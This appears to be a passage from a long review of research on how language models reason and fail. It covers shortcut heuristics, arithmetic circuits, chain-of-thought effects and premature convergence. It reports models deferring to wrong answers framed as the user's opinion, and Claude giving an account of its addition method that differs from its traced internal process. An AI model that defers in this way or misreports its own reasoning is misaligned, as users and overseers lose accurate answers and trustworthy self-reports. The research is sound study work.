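Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to each problem and presented it as the user's opinion. A wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by an average of 11% relative to each model's earlier score. The same answer with a faulty justification written for the purpose lowered it by 7%. Wrong answers that one of the tested models had produced earlier, shown with that model's reasoning, had the largest effect. They lowered accuracy by 34%, which would take a model from 60% to about 40%.

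All 16 configurations lost accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the top performers on the unaltered problems but were highly vulnerable to the model-written arguments. Gemini 3 Flash held up best.

The researchers suggest that one model's wrong arguments persuade other models because they read like correct answers. That is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the argument's style. The model-written arguments could also support a different wrong answer, one that a fairly strong model had reached and that other models might favour anyway. And because the prompt presented the argument as the user's own, some models may have deferred to the user without being convinced. Either explanation would be a concern when one model checks another's work.

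### Comparing two things by size

The study of rivers, cities and mountains by Lehmann and colleagues shows most clearly how reliance on cues changes with a model's size. The researchers tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They measured each cue's effect by dividing a model's accuracy when the cue favoured the right answer by its accuracy when the cue favoured the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect.

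The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for association with words like "longest". Order of mention was the strongest cue, and for most of the small and mid-sized models it mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. In the largest models, having the right numbers multiplied accuracy by about 1.5.

The researchers then tried to predict each model's choices without using sizes. Their statistical predictor used only which of the two things was more famous and which name had the stronger association, and it could also learn a preference for the first or second position. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers for size did. For larger models, the numbers predicted better, although the simple predictor remained competitive. The comparison somewhat favours the predictor, because the researchers fitted it to each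 model's past choices but did not fit the numbers.

Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B produced more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but did worse at comparing, so better knowledge doesn't explain the larger models' advantage. The larger models were more selective about when to use their numbers. When a 32-billion-parameter model followed its numbers rather than the cues, the two numbers were on average 0.79 standard deviations further apart than when it followed the cues. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only about 0.04. These models are all small by current standards, so the study doesn't show whether the remaining bias disappears in the largest ones.

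### What longer reasoning changes

Three Qwen3 models also made comparisons after writing a chain of thought. Their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points, and their choices agreed with their own numbers more often, but still not always. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that a model often seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify the choice. In other cases, it produced different numbers from those it gave when asked directly.

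Extended reasoning greatly improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers on the nested sentences. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, at the deepest level of nesting.

| Questions | Standard, plausible | Standard, implausible | With reasoning, plausible | With reasoning, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Medium | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

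For Claude, reasoning nearly closed the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences on easy questions, but it opened a 13-point gap on medium ones, where there had been almost none. At the shallowest level, reasoning lowered accuracy on medium questions about implausible sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%. Some medium questions only ask how many things a sentence mentions. On one of these, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 both reached the correct count of four and then began to doubt it. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, so Claude's improvement on the easy questions may not be typical.

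A model can still prefer a sensible reading to the grammatical one when it writes out its reasoning. Gemini chose "cycled around" as a bicycle's action because it made sense, although the grammar required "orbited". In another sentence, a teacher read a mailman his rights, but Gemini answered that nobody had. DeepSeek answered the same question correctly after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, and Claude did so after 601 tokens.

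Reasoning helped most on *LogicSkills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 98.8% on judging conclusions and 98.7% on constructing countermodels, without the large gap between the two tasks that GPT-4o had. In the probability study, models with reasoning generally did better on the counterintuitive problems, and models without it had the weakest results on disguised puzzles. But reasoning did not clearly protect models against wrong arguments in the prompt.

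This difference may arise because a chain of thought serves as external memory, which helps with nested clauses and long lists of premises. It helps less when the misleading idea becomes part of the reasoning, either as a persuasive argument or as an interpretation that makes more sense than the actual wording. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning helps with the link between sentence patterns and topics, since Shaib and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

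### How often the best models still fail

Most of these studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, gives more recent results. Of its 136 prompt families, a typical model among the five best was fully consistent on about 86% and slipped at least once in the other 19 or so. The five models' scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Weaker models were far less consistent. Kelly and colleagues compared the share of families in which a model could succeed with the share in which it always succeeded, and the difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models. A model may therefore look dependable in a quick trial but fail often in repeated use.

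The exam doesn't measure how often models get everyday questions wrong, because its designers kept only starting questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and that a failure would look absurd. Most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and at most 27% came from mistakes about wording, logic and arithmetic.

Trick questions in plain text are becoming a weaker test of the best models. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 such questions and other everyday reasoning problems, on which people averaged 83.7%. Its creators have crossed out a claim on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%. The human average came from only nine people, so the 1.8-point difference meant little.

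## How shortcuts form inside a network

Some shortcuts can survive training because they almost never fail on the training data. Training penalises wrong answers, so a shortcut that rarely fails incurs only a small penalty.

### The cost of rare exceptions

In pretraining, each prediction has a loss, a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Training makes many small changes to the network, each meant to lower the average loss.

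Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a surface rule picks the right one 99% of the time. A model that knows nothing gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is 0.693. A model that knows only the rule does best by giving the rule's answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is then 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056. Learning the rule has saved 0.637, and learning to handle the exceptions as well can save at most another 0.056. The rarer the exceptions, the more lopsided the comparison becomes:

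| The rule fails on | Loss saved by learning the rule | Most that handling the exceptions can still save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question in 10 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| 1 question in 100 | 0.637 | 0.056 |
| 1 question in 10,000 | 0.692 | 0.001 |

The car-wash question may be a case of this. Most short trips that people write about are probably walkable, so a model would lose little by ignoring the exceptions. This is a guess that depends on how often such exceptions appear in the training text.

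The argument explains why a model learns a shortcut first, but it explains less well why the shortcut lasts. Once the model has learned the rule, the exceptions cause most of the remaining loss (0.046 of the 0.056 in the example), so further training can still correct the shortcut if the exceptions come up often enough.

Pan and colleagues review experiments consistent with this account. In one, researchers trained networks on single facts and on conclusions that combine several facts. The higher the ratio of conclusions to single facts, the sooner the networks switched from memorising answers to combining the facts. In another, models doing arithmetic without written steps often treated operations as if order didn't matter, even when it did. This shortcut worked on problems that followed a fixed template, but performance fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the premises.

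### Following 226 − 68 through a network

Arithmetic is one of the few tasks for which researchers have traced such rules to individual neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. After "226 - 68 =", it therefore has to produce 158 in one pass through its layers, with no written steps.

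Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one position in the text to another. The other part, called an MLP, consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron becomes active for certain inputs, and its activity can raise the scores of certain output tokens. For this subtraction, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Neurons in the first layer add numerical properties to each number, such as whether it is greater than 100 or ends in 8.
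2. Attention copies the information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the last position in the text.
3. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position respond to properties of the two numbers or of their difference. Together they raise the score of 158 above all others.

One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, for example when the first number is even. Others respond to digit patterns, such as a 5 in the tens place of the answer.

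No such rule gives the answer by itself, but a few together can. For example, three rules might each add one point to every number they fit: "between 150 and 180", "5 in the tens place" and "ends in 8". Then 158 gets three points, 152 and 168 get two each, and 148 gets one. The real network combines many more rules, and each adds a different amount to the score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

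To check that they had found the relevant parts, the researchers replaced the activity of everything else in the network with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then scored the correct answer on a scale from 0, for a network with all its activity averaged, to 1, for the intact network. This score, called faithfulness, was 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep it high. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

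Using this method, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of whole-number divisions and 84% of multiplications right with numbers up to 300. The researchers compared 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong. The failed prompts matched more rule neurons on average, so a lack of rules was not the problem. But the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those prompts. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts they ought to cover, and others add little to the right answer's score. The weaker push probably explains only some of the errors, because the difference was small.

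To see how the rules develop, the researchers examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in training. Some of the final rules were already present at step 23,000 of 143,000, and more appeared gradually. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced a different method. However, the finished model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so it is a poor guide to how a model learns to calculate well.

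These rules look like shortcuts, but the network as a whole doesn't fit the definition, because its answers change when the problem does. Many crude rules together can follow a problem's structure closely. For example, if 226 becomes 227, a different mix of neurons responds and the answer should change to 159.

### Order in the bag

Later work found more organisation than the word "bag" suggests. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The network first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary addition, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the model gave the wrong month, the error often occurred in the conversion. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, the network could reach the correct sum, 30, but fail to convert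 it to June.

In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the layer's share of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with different periods. One group tracks whether the sum is odd or even, another its remainder after division by 5, and another its last digit. Groups with periods of 20, 50 and 100 help to place the sum in a wider range. This is closer to a compact general method than to a set of memorised cases, although the researchers examined only one model.

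The format of a problem also affects whether a model gets the right answer. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same multiplications in three formats, and it solved 75% of them as symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. The model relied on a shared core of neurons for all three formats. When it solved a problem in one format and failed in another, the researchers copied those neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications.

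Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly come from the wrong activity in the right neurons. But the copied activity may already have contained the answer. If so, the repair shows that these neurons determine the answer, though the original mistake may have occurred earlier in the network.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the total, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5.

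When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the tracing showed that it had used a different process. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding in a single pass.

The tracing is incomplete. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that it follows the calculation through a "replacement model", in which easier-to-interpret parts stand in for some of the original ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The main finding has some independent support, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of addition features in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

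### Two ways to sort a list

The arithmetic studies analyzed language models that were already trained. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) instead trained many tiny networks to sort lists, usually of 16 different whole numbers. The two-layer networks differed only in their random starting weights. They all learned to sort lists of that length perfectly, but two different methods emerged among them.

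When the researchers switched off attention in the second layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while others got almost every list wrong. They call the first group's method single-stage and the second group's two-stage. Only the two-stage networks could also sort much longer lists. The single-stage networks failed even at the length they had trained on when the list was a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56.

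The gaps between the numbers explain much of this. To write the next number, a network has to find the smallest number in the list larger than the one it just wrote. If the list contains K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For 16 numbers between 1 and 256, that is 257/17, or about 15. For 64 numbers it is about 4, and for all 256 it is exactly 1.

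Training lists contain almost one pair of consecutive numbers on average. The chance that all 16 numbers in a list are consecutive is only about 1 in 4 × 10²². Each network trained on about 246 million lists, so its training almost certainly included none of this kind, and its loss could fall almost to zero however badly it handled them.

Crowded numbers cause trouble because attention gives each number in the list a weight, and in single-stage networks the weight spreads over several candidates. On average, about 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of the weight, and the rest of the network had to pick the right one from this blend. In two-stage networks, the average was about 1.5 for each layer. On lists eight times as long, the average rose to 8.7 in the single-stage networks but only to 3.1 in the first layer of the two-stage ones.

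In two-stage networks, the first layer seems to handle mostly small gaps and the second mostly large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer appears to supply an upper limit, so that the second can search between the current number and that limit.

Both methods reach almost zero training loss, so the loss barely favors one over the other. In one experiment with 100 networks per condition, 26% became two-stage when both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 0.010. All of the networks became two-stage when the second layer's starting size was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead.

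Gatmiry and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the length of the training lists. Single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers scored 89% on fully consecutive lists, and those trained on 64 scored 100%. But long lists contain few large gaps, and the largest gap the networks could handle shrank as the training lists got longer. The networks did worse on whichever inputs had become rare in training, which is good evidence for the explanation.

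It is much less certain how far the result extends to real language models, because these networks had only one attention head (a separate attention unit) per layer and language models have many. When the researchers gave each layer two heads, every network in one experiment used the single-stage method, and all of them could sort longer lists. The failure is therefore specific to a very small design, rather than a problem with single-stage sorting in general.

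### Simple solutions are not always shortcuts

Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions, a tendency called simplicity bias, and expect those solutions to work better on new inputs. In the sorting experiment the simpler method did worse on longer lists, but simple solutions aren't always shortcuts. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers, this time allowing repeats. Again only some networks relied on the second layer's attention, and the single-stage networks, which didn't, did better on longer lists.

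The two-stage networks failed when many numbers lay close to the smallest one, which happens more often as lists grow. The single-stage networks coped better with such lists but were worse at handling repeated numbers. The researchers suggest a reason. Attention turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score. If the smallest number has score a₁, and n copies of the next smallest each have score a₂, the smallest number gets more weight than all the copies together only if

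a₁ − a₂ > ln n

With eight copies, the scores must differ by at least 2.08, whereas with one copy any difference is enough. Each method had its own difficult inputs, and what mattered was whether longer lists made them more common. The number of layers a method uses doesn't determine that.

### What written steps change

The networks above had to calculate each number they output without writing down any intermediate steps. How much a chain of thought helps depends on what the model writes down.

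Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version gave only the answer and was right 56.4% of the time. Another first listed the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" and "divide both sides by −4", and was right 58.7% of the time. A third also wrote out the equation that each operation produced, such as 2x + 13 = 33, and was right 97.3% of the time.

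Naming the operations helped very little, because a model that writes "divide both sides by -4" without the result still has to combine all the operations within its layers when it gives the answer. Writing each new equation turns the problem into a series of short calculations that each need only the latest line.

Extra length doesn't explain the gain. In a second task, the model answered questions about where characters in a story thought objects were. A version that updated the full situation after each sentence was right 86.6% of the time. A version that only retold the story and described each change was right 43.8% of the time, although its reasoning was about three-quarters as long.

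Larger models may also work mostly from recent results. Nadgir and colleagues limited two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to the question and their most recent tokens. With a window about a tenth as long as the average chain of thought, both kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on school-level word problems and 80% on harder mathematics.

Each short calculation still happens in a single pass, so the rules inside the network matter. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right, so if its errors are independent, it will complete ten in a row without an error only about 74% of the time. Writing out the results at least gives the model, or someone checking its work, a chance to find the error.

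Writing out every equation also makes it easier for an error to spread. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, which the model then had to undo. When each step had a 30% chance of being replaced, the version that wrote every equation solved 190 problems, while the version that only listed operations solved 428. The equation-writing version tended to carry a mistake from one equation into the next. The operations-only version depended less on its own text, and even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps.

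## What premature convergence is and how it is measured

A language model converges prematurely when it settles on an answer before doing the work that the answer depends on. An answer has settled at the point in the chain of thought after which it no longer changes. The text can still contain every step of a solution, even if the model wrote most of them after settling. Researchers can estimate when an answer settles by cutting the text short and making the model answer at once. Showing that the model hadn't yet done the necessary work is harder, and many studies of early settling don't attempt it.

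A model can settle on an answer early without converging prematurely. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chain of thought in which GPT-OSS-20B looks for the inverse of 997 modulo 1000, the number whose product with 997 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1000. The model finds 333, confirms that 997 × 333 = 332,001, states its answer, and then derives 333 again by another method. The second derivation is redundant, but the answer wasn't premature because the model worked it out before stating it. A premature answer can also be correct, for example if a model guesses 333 and then writes a justification for it.

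### Similar failures

In premature convergence, the text continues after the answer has settled. Ending the text too soon is a different problem, because the answer may still be open and more reasoning might have changed it. Software that cuts reasoning short to save tokens can cause this second problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten such methods, which stop a model when some signal suggests it is ready to answer. On mathematics and science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 82.4% with its full reasoning and between 45.0% and 82.4% with the various methods. R1-Qwen3-8B fell from 74.9% to 28.6% with the worst method, slightly below the 29.7% it scored with no reasoning.

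"Underthinking" has two meanings in this literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, use it for dropping a promising approach before working it out. A model that underthinks in this second sense may still write a lot, because it keeps switching approaches.

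Wang and colleagues split the responses of models such as DeepSeek-R1 into separate lines of attack, which they call thoughts. Wrong responses were much longer than right ones and switched far more often. This could simply mean that the models didn't understand the problems, so the researchers gave two judge models the correct answer and asked whether each thought could lead to it. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one thought that passed. To measure the waste, they scored each wrong response as

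1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought) / (all tokens)

In one response with 25 thoughts, the first thought was correct and ended at token 411 of 7,681, but the model finished with a guess. The response's score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. A response with no correct thought scores 0.

The 70% figure may be much too high, because the judges approved 18% of incorrect thoughts in a check. If such errors were independent, a response with ten incorrect thoughts would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges approved. An experiment by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence. They made words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively", less probable, which improved accuracy without any retraining. *SmartSwitch* (2025) points out that a model has to be able to leave an approach that fails, so switching is not a fault in itself.

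Some runs reach the token limit before the model finishes reasoning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 200 AIME problems and up to 10,000 tokens for each. The model finished its reasoning on 56.5% of them and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 43.5% it was still writing at the limit, and only 11.5% of its answers were right. Difficulty, judged by a problem's position in the exam, explained less than 19% of the variation in whether the model finished. Memorisation doesn't explain the pattern either. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training, it finished 11 and got all of them right, but got none of the other 19 right.

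Some of these runs might have finished with a higher token limit. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) raised the limit for a smaller model from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens on a different set of problems, and the share of unfinished runs fell from 44% to 11%.

A model can also reach the right answer, keep reasoning, and end up with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking and distinguish it from verbose overthinking, in which the extra text is redundant but the answer stays right.

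### The forced-answer probe

To find out when an answer settles, researchers use a forced-answer probe:

1. The model writes its whole chain of thought and final answer without interference.
2. The researchers divide the chain of thought at checkpoints, such as the end of each sentence or every 512 tokens.
3. They give the model the question again with the text up to one checkpoint, followed by the marker that ends reasoning and an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
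4. They record the answer, and often the probability the model gives it.
5. They repeat this at every checkpoint and compare the forced answers with the final one.

As an invented example, suppose a model has to count the even three-digit numbers that use the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 at most once each. Ignoring the word "even" gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Since the last digit has to be 2 or 4, the right answer is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The researchers force an answer after each tenth of the text:

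| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 24 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The right answer first appears at checkpoint 3 but settles only at checkpoint 6. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a model can give the right answer if asked at a given checkpoint and whether that answer stays right at every later checkpoint. Studies that use the first appearance will report earlier times than those that use the last change.

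The brief appearance of 12 at checkpoint 3 may be noise. One remedy is to count a change only when the new answer appears at two checkpoints in a row. In the example, this rule leaves one change instead of three but dates it to checkpoint 7.

Whether a model has settled on an answer is also clear only in hindsight. At checkpoint 2 the model had given the same answer twice, and nothing in those two answers showed that it would later give a different one.

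### How early answers settle

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, divide the step at which the answer settles by the total number of steps. In the example above, this convergence ratio is 6/10 = 0.6. They report that models typically settle on answers to mathematics problems after 60% of the steps. But for the 32-billion-parameter model they examined most closely, the most common ratio varied widely between tests. It was near 0 for factual questions, around 0.8 for school-level and competition mathematics, and near 0.9 for the hardest tests, AIME and GPQA-Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions).

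Liu and Wang also tried stopping the model as soon as several forced answers in a row agreed. This raised accuracy on factual questions from 35.0% to 38.4%, but lowered it from 91.0% to 55.0% on MATH-500 competition problems and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME. In the invented example, stopping after two matching answers would end the reasoning at checkpoint 2 with the answer 24.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on four kinds of task. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. How often the answer changed varied widely by task. Before any smoothing, it never changed in 98% of queries that required choosing a software tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 54% of search queries, but in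 only 19% of mathematics problems with numeric answers. For the other models, the mathematics figure ranged from 8% to 31%.

On the most structured of the four tasks, the answer usually changed. Many of the changes were brief, and smoothing reduced the average number for Qwen3-4B on the mathematics problems from 7.2 to 1.6. Even on much harder tests, the text after the last change made up 32% to 67% of the reasoning.

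In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as well as answers. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, they made the model answer and recorded the answer's probability. The commitment boundary is the sentence that produces the largest rise in that probability. If the probabilities after five sentences are 0.20, 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93, the boundary is the fourth sentence. Such jumps are common. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

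The boundary's position depended strongly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the text, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later revised it, so the early text could affect the final answer.

To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered some of the numbers in it by up to 5 and forced an answer again. When they altered 20% of the numbers, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the text at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. With half the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively.

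Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer, but altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, which is more than that wording suggests. The comparison between early and later text is also somewhat uneven, because runs with altered later text still contained an intact derivation, whereas runs with altered early text contained nothing that could correct the damage.

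### Stopping now or continuing

Whether a model should stop depends on two probabilities at the same point in the text. One is the chance that its answer is right if it stops now, which Zhou and colleagues call the commitment. The other, the verdict, is the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. The accuracy gained by stopping is

commitment − verdict

Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the first chain's current answer has a 75% chance of being right, stopping there raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points. If the second's has only a 25% chance, stopping lowers it by the same amount. A tool that predicts only whether the final answer will be right gives both chains 50%, so it does not distinguish them. Once an answer has settled, the current and final answers are equally likely to be right, and stopping saves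 tokens without changing accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept reasoning past a point where it would have answered correctly if forced to stop. They chose 379 such points without looking at how the original runs ended, and let the model continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, so a few problems caused most of the losses. Even a perfect stopping rule, with access to the correct answers, would have raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 79.1% for this model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

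Caldarella and colleagues found larger losses in small models that reason about images. The models reached a right answer but ended on a wrong one in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions. Misread images contributed to these losses. The method may also have inflated the figures, because the researchers forced an answer after every line of reasoning and counted the first right one, even if it was a lucky guess. Someone guessing independently at a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Forced answers from one chain are not independent, so guessing should have a smaller effect here. Caldarella and colleagues add that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where they found fewer losses, but the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

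Average accuracy among unfinished runs can make longer reasoning look harmful when it isn't. If three of four runs currently have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the runs still going drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In Zhou and colleagues' data, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points as the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy in the runs that continued rose by 8.5 points, but losing the successful runs that finished lowered the average by 16.8.

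### Agents that settle on a course

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a search engine. If it settles on a wrong interpretation early, it may search for the wrong things from then on. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked inside an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B for signs that it had settled on an interpretation. They ran it ten times on each of 100 questions that required looking things up, and compared the network's internal activity across runs at the fourth step. When the activity was more similar, the runs tended to differ less in length (a correlation of −0.35).

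This similarity averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Similarity therefore could not be used to tell whether the agent was right. The link with run length was also absent on hard questions (−0.02). Much of the link probably came from the agent finding the same documents in each run, since it disappeared once Mehta and Datta accounted for overlap in the retrieved text.

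They also told the agent to commit to a strategy. With this instruction, its runs were more uniform than with filler text of the same length, but not more accurate. They consider settling premature only if the agent does it before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course, and they observed no such case in their experiments.

### When settling is premature

Early settling may only mean that a problem was easy. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found good evidence for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, answers forced early in the reasoning already matched the final one. Agreement rose more gradually on GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. They could read the final answer from the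 largest model's internal activity earlier than they could with the smaller models, probably because the largest had learned more of the answers.

Scalena and colleagues left out problems that a model could solve without reasoning, and Gemma 4 still settled in the first quarter of its text, so easy problems don't fully explain early settling. They conclude that the choice of model matters more than difficulty, though leaving out the easiest problems would make difficulty seem less important. Some of the remaining problems may also need only a little reasoning, and settling after three lines is not premature if three lines are enough.

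The other difficulty is that a forced answer may be a guess that the model would not have kept. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 points where the model had the right answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. But when the model continued reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the false correction (94.4%). The forced answers made it look as if the model had abandoned the right answer, when it would nearly always have returned to it.

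The forcing phrase may affect the result. Caldarella and colleagues used a confident one that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". But when Zhou and colleagues cut off 160 chains of thought without a forcing phrase, 69% produced no answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that some models kept reasoning after the marker that should have ended it, so their forced answers may reflect extra reasoning.

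A forced answer can also hide a model's uncertainty. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that predicts future events. On 67% of questions, the forced answer matched the answer the model usually gave after reasoning. But the forced answers were spread over several candidates, and reasoning helped the model choose among them.

These objections apply mainly to a single forced answer. A long series of identical forced answers is better evidence that the answer has settled, but a model that makes a good first guess and then checks it carefully would produce the same series. *TERMINATOR* (2026) notes that on harder problems a model may need the later text to correct itself.

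Calling an answer premature therefore takes evidence about the reasoning as well as the timing. Suppose the model in the counting example gives 24 at all ten checkpoints and first mentions the word "even" in the sixth part of its text. A researcher could check whether the answer has settled by changing the forcing phrase and letting the model continue several times from an early checkpoint. The researcher could also remove "even" from the question to test whether the model had already used the word without writing it down. If the early answer is still 24, the model probably had not used that constraint. The evidence that the answer was premature would be strongest if the model later wrote that the last digit must be 2 or 4 and still answered 24. Testing whether settling early causes wrong answers would take a separate experiment that changes when the model settles.

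## Whether settling early causes wrong answers

Early settling may be correlated with wrong answers without causing them. A hard problem can lead a model to guess early, and guesses at hard problems are usually wrong, but a later guess might be no better. Early settling causes errors only if the same model does better on the same problem when it settles later.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

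Gai and colleagues first ran a correlational analysis on chains of thought from two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They applied the forced-answer probe at eleven checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of the text, sampling several answers at each and recording the share that matched the model's final answer. They then computed the rank correlation between this share and the checkpoint's position, which is 1 if the share rises at every checkpoint and about 0 if it has no trend. They classified chains with a correlation below 0.4 as prematurely confident and the rest as progressively confident.

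Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, audited the reasoning. It split each chain into single statements, checked them against the question and the earlier statements, and flagged flaws such as misreadings, contradictions and unsupported conclusions. Prematurely confident chains had more flaws on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, progressive | Chains with a flaw, premature | Chains with a flaw, progressive |
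|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
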